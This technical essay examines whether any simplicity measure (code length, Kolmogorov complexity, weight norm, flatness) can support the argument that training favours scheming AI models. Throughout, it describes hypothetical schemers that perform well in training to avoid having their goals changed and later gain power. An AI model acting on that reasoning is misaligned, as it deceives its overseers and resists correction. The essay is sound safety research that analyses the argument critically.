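# Requirements a Simplicity Measure Must Meet Before It Can Compare Motivations in a Neural Network

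## What does it mean to call one motivation simpler than another?

In AI safety research, a simplicity argument is an argument that training will probably give an AI system a particular goal because that goal is simpler than the alternatives. The best-known example is about schemers, which are models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for the sake of some other goal. Several researchers have argued that a schemer's goal can be simpler than a well-behaved model's, and that this makes training more likely to produce schemers. An argument like this needs a simplicity measure, a rule that gives each network, algorithm or goal a complexity score, where lower means simpler. People who make the argument have mostly left the rule vague or switched between several rules as if they were the same.

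A motivation, or learned goal, is whatever in a trained network explains which outcomes or actions the network favors. It may be spread across the network, and some researchers doubt that it is more than a pattern in behavior. The AI researcher Nora Belrose calls the opposing view "goal realism" and argues against it.

### Why training leaves the goal open

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a long list of numbers, its weights or parameters. Large language models have billions or trillions of them. Training usually begins with random weights and changes them a little at a time. A loss function gives one number for how badly the network does on the training examples, and gradient descent works out, for each weight, which way to nudge it so that the loss falls. If w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss, one step is

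w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss in the direction of each weight and η is a small step size. Most training estimates the slopes from a random handful of examples at each step, which is why people speak of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning the network takes actions and receives a score, the reward, and the updates make the actions that led to higher reward more likely.

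The reward in this recipe depends only on what the network does, so two networks that act alike throughout training earn the same reward even if their goals differ. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a much-cited example, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, which had nearly the same result during training. This is called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes it to a proxy goal that leads to much the same behavior as the intended goal in the training environment but not in new ones.

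Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They trained agents to walk through small mazes to one object, such as a red cross, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. An agent that values red things and an agent that values crosses do equally well at this task. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object each agent reached first. For about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape tended to affect the choices more than color, although the reward had never favored either.

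So the training prior, rather than the reward, determined the outcome. The training prior is the probability of each outcome before the training data are taken into account. The network's architecture, its starting weights and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) fix this prior. Machine-learning researchers also use the term "inductive biases" for this. To make a simplicity argument is to claim that the prior favours simple outcomes.

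A simplicity measure can predict what a network will learn only if it scores the options before anyone sees the result of training. Hubinger's influential talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) comes close to inferring simplicity from the result instead. In his example, a classifier learns to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another. When the colors are swapped, the network always sorts by color, which he explains by saying that color is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. In Brown and Young's mazes, networks usually followed shape rather than color. The two set-ups differ considerably and the results don't contradict each other, but someone who infers simplicity from the outcome would have to call color simpler in one case and shape simpler in the other, and could not have predicted either result.

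### Four kinds of model and the argument for schemers

Carlsmith (2023) treats the argument most fully in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AIs will fake good behavior during training. He compares four kinds of model that could all do well in training. Suppose training rewards an AI for getting gold coins within an episode. An episode is roughly the period of time in which the consequences of the AI's actions affect how training updates it.

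A "training saint" pursues the specified goal, which is whatever training rewards, in this case gold coins on the episode. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" pursues something that coincided with that goal during training. It might want gold objects of any kind, which coincided with wanting coins because coins were the only gold objects around. If gold cupcakes were easier to reach, this model would go for the cupcakes and lose reward. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" understands that it is in training and wants the reward itself, like an engineer who cares about his performance reviews and not about the widgets he builds.

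The schemer also aims at the reward, but only as a means. Carlsmith imagines a would-be composer whose employer has connected his brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make him better at engineering widgets. The composer might build the best widgets he can so that the machine doesn't change his love of music before he gets free of it. He might do the same if he loved stamps instead, as long as that gave him a reason to care about what happens after he leaves. Similarly, if performing well in training is a good way for a model to gain power later, then a very wide range of long-term goals would give it a reason to perform well, since power helps with most of them.

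That is the observation on which the simplicity argument rests. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Many different networks would earn high reward in training, and among them training favors the simpler ones.
2. All of these networks need a good picture of the world and a good way of making plans, so the differences in complexity between them come mainly from their goals.
3. A model that is not a schemer earns high reward only if its goal stays close to what the training rewards, or to the reward itself. Few goals do, and if the training rewards something complicated, such as acting in accordance with human values, those few may all be complicated.
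4. Almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode could lead a model to scheme, and a schemer earns high reward whatever the content of its goal.
5. So the simplest goal that makes a schemer is probably simpler than the simplest goal that makes a high-reward model of another kind.
6. So training leans towards schemers.

Step 5 compares the lowest complexity score in a large group of goals with the lowest in a small group. The large group need not contain the lower of the two, because the measure determines each goal's score and the small group is not a sample from the large one. If scores were assigned at random, the large group would nearly always contain the lower score, just as the lowest of a million lottery numbers is nearly always below the lowest of ten. But if a measure gives "get gold coins on the episode" a very low score, schemers would have little or no advantage in a training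 run that rewards gold coins. Carlsmith points out that the specified goal may be that simple.

The simplicity argument is closely related to the counting argument, which says that schemers are likely just because so many goals would produce them. The counting argument doesn't need a notion of simplicity, and its critics include Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Carlsmith warns against conflating the two arguments. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and is trained with ordinary methods, but he gives the simplicity argument little independent weight in that estimate, partly because he suspects that the differences in simplicity are tiny. Hubinger relies on it much more. His best guess is that gradient descent will make models deceptive by default, and in the version of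 his case where the path training takes doesn't matter, simplicity is the deciding factor.

### Hubinger's sum and Carlsmith's two notions

Step 2 of the argument goes back to a toy picture in Hubinger's talk. He imagines a model as three pieces: a world model, which holds its knowledge of how things are; an optimization procedure, which finds ways to bring things about; and a goal for the procedure to work on. With C for complexity,

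C(model) ≈ C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(goal).

He then assumes that every model good enough to succeed in training has essentially the same world model and the same optimization procedure. When we subtract one model's total from another's, those two terms cancel:

C(schemer) − C(saint) ≈ C(schemer's goal) − C(saint's goal).

Hubinger's own comparison has three classes of model where Carlsmith's has four. The first contains the full training objective. The second contains a pointer, the extra information that makes a concept already in the world model serve as a goal. The third is the schemer, which he calls deceptively aligned. The full objective takes more information to specify as whatever training is meant to instill becomes more complex, and so, to a lesser degree, does the pointer. The schemer's goal takes a fixed amount, about what is needed to specify "paperclips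 over the long term." Once the training objective is complex enough, then, the schemer should be the simplest of the three. Hubinger doesn't expect real networks to be structured this way, but he uses the calculation because it is possible to reason with, and he thinks the conclusion will carry over.

The meaning of C is less settled than the equation suggests. The talk describes it first as the length of the code that would write the algorithm down, then as the number of bits needed to single out a model among all possible models, and then as the number of models in each class. These measures can rank two classes differently, because a very large class may contain no short program, while the only member of another class may be very short. Hubinger recognizes that counting a class's members is different from finding its simplest one, but he holds that the simplest member is usually a good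 enough stand-in for the whole class.

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are "often problematically vague," and he separates two notions that could give the argument some substance. Re-writing simplicity takes the algorithm that a network's weights carry out, imagines someone re-writing it in a programming language such as Python, and asks how long the program would be. It presupposes that there is some more abstract algorithm to re-write, so that the program does not simply copy out the network weight by weight. Parameter simplicity skips the re-writing and asks how many of its parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity, since it does away with the arbitrary choice of a language and deals in a resource that SGD really does have to allocate. How one would count the parameters he leaves open. (He also sets aside a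 usage on which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand," which would make the first step of the argument true by definition.)

Code length and parameter count often rank motivations the same way, but they can disagree. A program can loop, so three lines of code can run a hundred times without making the program longer. An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through each layer once, so to repeat an operation a hundred times it has to lay out the repetitions in successive layers, each with its own weights. A goal that requires a lot of repetition could therefore be simpler than another goal by code length but more complex by parameter count.

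Simplicity claims can also be ambiguous about what is being scored. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that "simplicity" in this area usually refers to the goal alone, not to all the weights involved in pursuing it. Their own simplicity argument concerns how many parameters a network uses to represent its motivation across every situation it meets in training. A single general motivation can cover all of those situations, while a patchwork of narrow habits needs a separate piece for each. By this measure, schemers and reward seekers both have an advantage over patchworks, but nothing yet favors schemers over reward seekers. This conclusion differs from Hubinger's, though both are described as being about simplicity.

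### A ranking without a measure

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) ranks motivations by simplicity without a measure behind the ranking. It argues that language models in their first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next piece of a text, are less likely to become schemers than other models are, because the goal of predicting well is so simple that "its complexity is competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals." The argument is that nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in knowing about the world, which every competent model needs to do anyway. The remaining instruction, to minimize prediction error, should be almost trivial to encode. "Satisfy human preferences," by contrast, stays complex even for a model with perfect knowledge, because the model still has to specify what counts as a human preference.

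This is plausible, but the paper defines complexity only "roughly", as description complexity given a good world model, and the authors name no language for the descriptions and compute no score for any of the goals. The ranking is also uncertain because, as they observe, a predictor needs more than the instruction to predict. It needs some idea of how the data reach it, which they call its camera, and of how to extend that idea to unfamiliar cases. They concede that, once the camera is counted, one of the simplest ways to get a good one might be to be a deceptive model, which can work out at runtime which camera would serve its ends. The schemer also needs a camera, one that watches whatever it cares about, so the comparison depends on which camera is simpler, and the authors do not settle that question.

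Carlsmith says he is confused about why prediction error should be importantly simpler than reward on the episode. Without a measure that would let them score the two and compare the results, he and Hubinger have only their intuitions about what is easy to write down.

### Four requirements

A measure that could settle such a disagreement has to meet at least four requirements.

- Invariance: the ranking must stay the same when only the description changes, such as the programming language or the coordinates of the weights. Otherwise two people can rank the same two goals in opposite orders just by writing them down differently, and neither has made a mistake.
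- Additivity: the score of a whole must follow from the scores of its parts by a known rule. Otherwise nobody can isolate the goal's share of a network's complexity, and the subtraction in Hubinger's sum has no justification.
- Grounding: a lower score must go with a higher chance that training produces the thing scored. Otherwise "simpler" may be true of a goal and still say nothing about what a trained model will want.
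- Consistent treatment of behavioral equivalence: when two goals or algorithms give the same outputs, either on every input or only on the training inputs, the measure must handle them by a stated rule. Otherwise one motivation may get two scores because it has two descriptions, or a saint and a schemer may share a score because they behaved alike in training.

Invariance requires only that a change of language keep the scores in the same order. The scores themselves can change, for example by all increasing by the same amount.

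This list collects objections that critics have made to particular measures, and nobody has published it as a standard. Carlsmith objects that re-writing simplicity depends on a programming language, and he also asks whether SGD selects for simplicity in any nontrivial sense. The worry about additivity appears in the comments on Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where RobertKirk argues that a model's goal and its world model share parts, so their complexities can't be separated and added. The requirement about behavioral equivalence comes from the way the problem is set up. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up to the post by Mallen and Shlegeris, stresses that near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

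Published lists of requirements for complexity measures are meant to help explain why networks do well on data they have not seen, not to compare motivations. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) requires that a measure apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for large trained models, and be something training can optimize directly. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) adopts three conditions from a 2017 paper: networks that learned real labels should score lower than networks that learned random ones, the score should be able to fall as the network grows, and among networks with no training errors, the score should correlate with performance on new data. These requirements are sensible, but they apply to whole networks and their accuracy. A saint and a schemer can be equally accurate on new data while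 the schemer has reason to cooperate, and a measure could meet all of these requirements without scoring goals at all.

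## Does the ranking depend on the language in which a goal is written down?

Code length, the first of Hubinger's measures, depends on the language used, and a goal that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another. A well-known theorem limits how much the language can matter. Carlsmith notes that discussions of algorithmic complexity often use this theorem as a reason to ignore the choice of language. He isn't sure when that is safe, or whether it is safe when comparing an AI's possible goals. Whether it is safe depends on how far apart the goals' scores are.

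### Program length and the invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take a machine U that reads a program p, a string of zeros and ones, and prints a result U(p) if it ever halts. With |p| for the number of bits in p,

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Tromp (2006) points out in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* that the first billion digits of π score low because a program of a few lines can calculate them. A billion coin tosses will almost certainly score about a billion, since no program is likely to be much shorter than one that lists them. The object x must be a string, so before a goal can be scored, someone must write it as one, perhaps as the text of a procedure that rates outcomes.

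The machine U must also be universal, which means that for every other machine V, some fixed string of bits, an interpreter for V, makes U process whatever follows it exactly as V would. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

The invariance theorem compares two such languages, A and B. Let i be an interpreter for B written in A, and let q be the shortest program for x in B. Then i followed by q is a program for x in A, and its length is |i| + K_B(x). The shortest program for x in A can't be longer than that, so

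K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + |i|.

Because the interpreter is the same for every x, moving from B to A adds at most a fixed number of bits. The same argument applies to moving from A to B.

The proof assumes that A accepts a B program unchanged, so that each bit of the program adds only one bit to the total length. Many languages that can carry out any computation don't allow this. *turing complete vs turing universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that being able to simulate any computation is a weaker property than universality. In Python source code, for example, a program for another language has to appear as quoted text. If the text may contain only printable characters, each one takes up eight bits but carries fewer than seven bits of content, so translation adds more bits the longer the program is. Measuring goals by the length of Python code therefore gives a weaker guarantee than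 the theorem's.

### How large the gap has to be

Suppose that moving from B to A costs at most c1 bits and moving from A to B costs at most c2. Suppose also that in A, goal g is simpler than goal h by d bits, so that K_A(h) − K_A(g) = d. In B, h can be at most c1 bits shorter than it was and g can be at most c2 bits longer, which gives

K_B(h) − K_B(g) ≥ d − (c1 + c2).

So the theorem guarantees that g remains the simpler goal only if the gap d is greater than c1 + c2. When the gap is smaller, the theorem does not determine which goal is simpler.

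In his paper, Tromp gives actual values for the constants. He designed a very small programming language, binary lambda calculus, in which every program is a function encoded as a string of bits. He compares it with binary combinatory logic, a closely related language that builds all its programs out of two basic functions. Running combinatory logic inside lambda calculus takes a prefix of 130 bits, and the reverse takes 617 bits, for a total of 747.

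Suppose the simplest goal that would make a model a schemer takes 400 bits in lambda calculus, and the simplest goal for a well-behaved model takes 450. A 50-bit gap is generous to the schemer, since it is Carlsmith's rough upper limit on what a schemer could save if its world model held 2^50 concepts. In combinatory logic, the schemer's goal could take from 270 to 1,017 bits and the other goal from 320 to 1,067. These ranges overlap, so the theorem doesn't determine which goal is simpler in that language.

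These two languages are unusually compact and unusually similar. Tromp's later web page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight instructions, that takes 829 bits in a byte-based version of lambda calculus. The universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose constructed in *The Emperor's New Mind* needs 5,495 bits to encode itself. Tromp also cites the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who wanted a measure that would differ from other natural measures by a few hundred bits at most. If such a measure exists, switching from it to another natural measure could reverse a ranking based on a gap of 50 bits, but not one based on a gap of several thousand.

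The constants are worst cases, so the ranking may well survive a change of language even when they don't guarantee it. If two goals are 50 bits apart, their order reverses only if the new language changes the difference between their lengths by more than 50 bits. But 50 bits is only about six characters of ordinary text, so a single concept that is built into the first language and has to be spelled out in the second could reverse the order.

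Measuring goals relative to a world model, which all the networks in the comparison already have, may not stop the ranking from depending on the language. A goal's conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it when the machine receives the world model as an extra input. The invariance theorem holds for this quantity too. A world model that contains an interpreter for B would shorten the translation, because a program in A could refer to the interpreter, perhaps in a few dozen bits, instead of including it. But the goals' descriptions would shrink too, because the world model supplies the concepts and a goal needs little more than a pointer to them. A few dozen bits may then be as much as the whole difference in complexity between two goals.

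### A one-bit program for any goal

Nothing in the definition of universality rules out a language that somebody has rigged. Let U be an ordinary universal machine and let s be the string for some goal, however intricate. Define a new machine V by two rules:

- V(0) = s
- V(1y) = U(y) for every string y

V is universal, because a 1 at the front of a program makes V run the rest of the program exactly as U would. In V's language the chosen goal has a one-bit program, and every other goal takes at most one bit more than in U's language.

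The construction comes from *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010), where s is the result of a million coin tosses. The paper uses the probability that a machine prints s when it reads random bits, which is roughly 2 to the power of minus the complexity of s. This probability is about 2^−1,000,000 for an ordinary machine and more than a half for the rigged one. Someone could rig a language in the same way to make either "act in accordance with human values" or "make paperclips" the simplest goal.

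The invariance theorem still holds between U and V. An interpreter for V written in U must contain s, so the constant in that direction is about as large as the complexity of s. The constant is fixed for any two languages, but no single constant works for every pair.

### The search for a natural language

Most people think using V is cheating. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar tailor-made language. It concludes that a stable definition would need a theory of which programming languages are acceptable, because the usual definition allows any language that can carry out every computation.

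Müller tried to supply such a theory. He noticed that V can simulate U with one extra bit of input, while U needs about a million extra bits to simulate V. Perhaps, then, natural machines are the ones that are easy to simulate. To make this precise, he defined a random walk over all the universal machines. The walk can start at any machine, which is fed a random bit. After reading that bit, the machine will respond to the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, and that machine is the next stop on the walk. (If one of the two possible bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other.) If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine is. One could then average a goal's probability over all machines, weighted by these shares, and get a complexity score that didn't depend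 on the choice of language.

Müller proved that there are no such shares. He constructed an endless sequence of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which Mi turns into its successor with probability 1 − 2^−i. The chance that a walk starting at M1 follows the sequence forever is at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

The walk has at least a 29% chance of never returning to its starting point, and it never settles down. He compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine is a slightly altered copy of the one before.

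Some restricted sets of machines have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set. If one set works, applying the same computable one-to-one relabeling to everything its machines print gives another that works just as well. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. A string describing the state of the gas could list the positions first or the velocities first, in any of several data formats, and the complexity of the state depends on which is used. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will face the same freedom to relabel. Unlike the result about the random walk, this wider conclusion is an argument and not a theorem, but it is persuasive because a method that treats all the relabelings alike has no way to pick one of them out.

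*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines, and suggests that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Even this is hard for goals, because there is no customary way to write "be honest" as a string of bits, and two reasonable ways could easily differ in length by more than 50 bits.

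Nelson Goodman raised an older form of this problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue," which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before the date was both green and grue, so why predict that the next one will be green? "Green" may seem simpler because we can define it without mentioning a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen after it."

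The same construction works for goals. Call a coin "gilver" if it is gold and turns up during training or silver and turns up later, and "solden" if it is silver and turns up during training or gold and turns up later. A model with the goal of collecting gold coins and a model with the goal of collecting gilver coins collect the same coins throughout training. In English, the gilver goal looks more complicated because its description must mention when training ends, but in a language whose basic words are "gilver" and "solden", the gold goal must mention this instead. Goodman's answer was that "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. That answer depends on a history of use, which a string of symbols doesn't contain. For a neural network, the closest equivalent may be the features it has already learned. If so, it would be better to look for the language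 in the network's weights than to use a programming language.

### Why the constant matters less for prediction

The invariance theorem has a good reputation because of its role in the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that covers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. These weights depend on the choice of universal machine. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains that this seems not to matter because enough data will override any difference that the choice of language made.

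Training data can't offset the effect of the language when two goals produce the same behavior in training. Data change the odds between two hypotheses only if one makes the data more probable than the other does. A training saint and a schemer that act alike on every training example make the training record equally probable, so no amount of training changes the initial odds or the language's contribution to them. A goal that consists of a pointer into a world model is also a short string, and Müller warns that a fixed constant, which hardly matters for long strings, can matter a great deal for short ones.

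In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) sets out the theorem that makes the method attractive. Suppose a predictor averages the forecasts of many others and gives predictor i the initial weight w(i). Each forecast's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On any sequence, the average's total score will be worse than predictor i's by at most −log w(i). If the weights come from program lengths, this penalty is roughly the length of i's program in bits.

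Yet the proof works for any positive weights that add up to no more than one, including weights that favor some long programs over shorter ones. The guarantee depends on including every computable predictor, not on preferring simple ones. Sterkenburg had similarly argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the method's supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that some computable rule can predict successfully. In his 2018 thesis, *Universal prediction*, he goes further and calls the idea of simplicity as compressibility problematic in itself. The invariance theorem justifies using one universal machine rather than another when the data are plentiful and informative, but it doesn't justify treating the machine's initial ranking of two particular hypotheses as a fact about which is simpler.

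### Simplicity realism

Carlsmith calls the view that simplicity is, in some deep sense, objective, and that the various measures all track it imperfectly, "simplicity realism." *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) takes this view openly and calls Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure of complexity." Carlsmith prefers not to assume the view but says it may have merit, because his impression is that different measures often give similar results. It certainly has some merit. People can tell that a thousand zeros are simpler than a thousand coin tosses without knowing which language is in use, and nearly everyone can see that V is a trick.

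If two languages can each interpret the other with a program of a few hundred bits, the theorem guarantees that they agree about which of two goals is simpler when the gap is several thousand bits. This holds whether or not simplicity is objective, so such agreement isn't evidence that it is. Agreement about small gaps would be stronger evidence, but it could arise because people designed most programming languages for similar jobs and gave them similar stocks of numbers, lists and loops. Better evidence would be agreement about goals with close scores between measures with quite different origins, such as code length and some property of trained weights. Carlsmith reports an impression and no test of this kind. A realist would also need to know which measure comes within 50 bits of the truth, because even if the difference in simplicity between a saint and a schemer is real, we can't use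 it to rank them if we measure it badly.

### Bennett's argument that complexity is an illusion

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) takes the opposite position. In Bennett's formalism, a fact is the set of environment states in which it holds. A language's vocabulary is the collection of facts it has words for. A statement is a set of these words that can all be true together, and its complexity is the number of words in it.

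Suppose there are four states, numbered 1 to 4, where fact a holds in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact b holds in states 1, 3 and 4. In a language with words for only a and b, specifying "state 1 or state 4" takes both words, so its complexity is two. A language with a word for every possible fact has a single word for "state 1 or state 4," so its complexity is one. Any other statement can also be reduced to one word in that language. Bennett concludes that without a limited vocabulary, which he calls an abstraction layer, all behaviors are equally simple, and that differences in complexity are therefore an illusion created by abstraction.

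He also explains why simple hypotheses nonetheless tend to do well on new cases. On his account, the cause is weakness, meaning how many possibilities a constraint leaves open. In his earlier experiments, constraints chosen for weakness generalized 110% to 500% more often than those chosen for simplicity. He argues that engineers and natural selection both favor vocabularies in which weak constraints take short forms, so simplicity accompanies good generalization without causing it.

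The proof of the main claim has a gap. Bennett counts two statements as equivalent if they have the same completions, where a completion of a statement is any statement that includes all its words. Under that definition, no two different statements are equivalent. For example, the pair {a, b} isn't equivalent to the single word for "state 1 or state 4," because {a, b} is a completion of itself and doesn't include that word. Defining statements as equivalent when they are true in the same states would fix this, and seems to be what he intends. But he measures weakness by counting completions, so the earlier theorems he relies on would need to be rechecked.

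A larger difficulty is that Bennett counts words instead of bits. Four states allow 16 possible facts, including the one that never holds, so it takes four bits to specify one of the 16 words for them. With n states it takes n bits. If every word has a code of the same length, all behaviors are equally complex, as Bennett wants, but nothing requires codes of the same length. With infinitely many facts it isn't possible, because there are only finitely many bit strings of any given length. Müller's construction can give a one-bit program to any goal, but there are only two one-bit programs, so at most two goals can have one at the same time. Most goals will need long programs in every language, though which goals get the short ones is arbitrary.

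Bennett's result is therefore an example of language dependence, and it supports the worry that a ranking of goals by simplicity has no meaning until someone fixes a vocabulary. Differences in simplicity can still be real for a system whose vocabulary is already fixed and limited, as any actual neural network's is, and Bennett accepts that they appear in that setting. He claims that simplicity has no causal influence on success at new tasks, assuming that all such tasks are equally probable. This claim leaves open which of several equally successful goals gradient descent will find.

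### What nobody can compute, and what compressors do instead

Even if everyone agreed on a language, no program could work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose one could. Then it would be easy to write another program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. This second program consists of the first one plus a few lines, which might come to 10,000 bits in all. But then a 10,000-bit program prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. (If the first program is itself longer than a million bits, a larger number will do, since it takes only a few more digits to write.)

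The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on the complexity of x. But comparing the upper limits for two goals doesn't show which goal is simpler. If somebody finds a 300-bit program for a schemer's goal and a 350-bit program for a saint's, there may still be an undiscovered 280-bit program for the saint's goal.

In practice people estimate complexity with compression software, which replaces the universal machine with a narrow language for a few kinds of regularity, such as repeated passages and frequent symbols. A 55-bit program on Tromp's web page prints exactly 65,536 ones, while the common compressors gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits to describe the same output. Both compressors would do far worse on the digits of π, which show no repetition they could use, and would give those digits about the same complexity score as random ones.

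A better compressor wouldn't remove the problem. Sterkenburg retells an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable method of predicting the next bit of a sequence, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. The method never learns to predict this sequence, and a compressor based on it would save nothing. Yet a short program can generate the sequence, since it needs only the prediction method and the rule for choosing each bit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a related problem. Different versions of the ideal method converge as data accumulate, but computable approximations to it lose that universal convergence. So a measure that people can run may also lack the property that made the choice of language look harmless.

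Statisticians have a more careful substitute in the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, start from a list of candidate models that the analyst has drawn up, and choose the model γ that minimizes

−log π(γ) − log p_γ(data)

where p_γ(data) is the probability that a distribution representing the model gives to the data, and π is a distribution over the candidates. Once the analyst has settled these ingredients, the score is well defined and often computable. But if two candidates stand for a saint and a schemer that behave alike in training, p_γ(data) is the same for both, and the ranking comes down to π, which the analyst chose.

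## Does the ranking change when the weights change but the network's behavior does not?

Three common scores are computed directly from the weights, which avoids having to choose a programming language. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares or its square root. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights move a small distance. Parameter count, which Carlsmith prefers to code length, is the number of weights a network uses. But all three scores can change while the network's behavior stays the same, because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior and the same weights have different values in different coordinates.

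### Two meanings of "reparameterization"

Researchers use "reparametrization" for two operations, which Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. A symmetry moves the network to other weights that compute the same function, while a change of coordinates relabels the whole space of weights without moving the network, like switching from miles to kilometers on a map.

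*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes two symmetries. First, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the neurons have no natural order. The second involves rectified neurons, which many networks use. These pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have another symmetry because their attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that rotating both matrices together leaves the scores unchanged.

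One way to change coordinates is to record the logarithm of each weight instead of the weight itself. Another is weight normalization, a common engineering trick that records a list of weights as a direction and a length.

### A network with two weights

Take a network with a single rectified neuron between its input and its output. For positive x,

output = w2 × w1 × x.

Suppose the correct output is x itself and the loss is

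L = ½(w1w2 − 1)².

Any two weights whose product is 1 have zero loss. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore compute the same function.

To measure flatness, we need the second derivatives of the loss, which say how sharply it curves. The table of these derivatives is the Hessian. At a positive pair with zero loss it is

H = [ w2²  1 ; 1  w1² ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The curvature is zero in the direction that leads along the curve of equivalent weights, and it is largest at right angles to that, where it equals w1² + w2². This is 2 at (1, 1) and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The squared norm is also w1² + w2², so it rises from 2 to 100.01 as well. By either score the second network is about fifty times as complex as the first, though no input could tell them apart. If a saint's network scored 2 and a schemer's scored 3, somebody could reverse the ranking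 by rescaling the saint's.

A change of coordinates can also remove the difference. With u = ln w1 and v = ln w2, the loss becomes ½(e^(u+v) − 1)², and its largest curvature is 2 at both networks.

### The case against flat minima

Flatness became a candidate for a simplicity measure in the 1990s, when Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that if a network's loss barely changes when its weights move, the weights can be rounded coarsely and the network described in fewer bits. Later experiments linked sharper minima to worse performance on new data, and by 2017 flatness was a popular explanation of why trained networks generalize.

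Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged this explanation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, using the kind of rescaling described above. They showed that if the loss has any curvature at a minimum of a rectified network, there is an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is as big as you like. Rescaling can also increase sharpness when it is defined as the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the weights. A third definition uses the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, but this volume is infinite for every minimum, so it can't rank them. In the two-weight network, for example, the low-loss strip around the curve w1w2 = 1 gets thinner as w1 grows, but its area between w1 = 1 and w1 = 10 equals its area between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on, so its total area is infinite.

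The paper showed that flatness can't explain good generalization until someone says which parameterization to use, and why. It didn't deny that the minima found in practice tend to be flatter when they generalize well.

It also suggested where the original argument had gone wrong. That argument relied on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A change of coordinates leaves KL divergence the same but can change flatness. In a rough count, recording w2 takes about 3.3 more bits at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), because an error in w2 does ten times as much damage. Recording w1 takes about 3.3 fewer bits, because an error in w1 does a tenth of the damage. The total number of bits is unchanged, but the largest curvature reflects only the extra bits for w2.

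### Measuring movement relative to the weights

The natural repair is to measure each weight's movement relative to the weight's size. In the example, multiplying each weight's second derivative by the square of that weight and adding the results gives w1²w2² + w2²w1² = 2 for both networks. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which is based on this idea. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the elementwise form of adaptive sharpness stays the same under any multiplication of individual weights that preserves the function.

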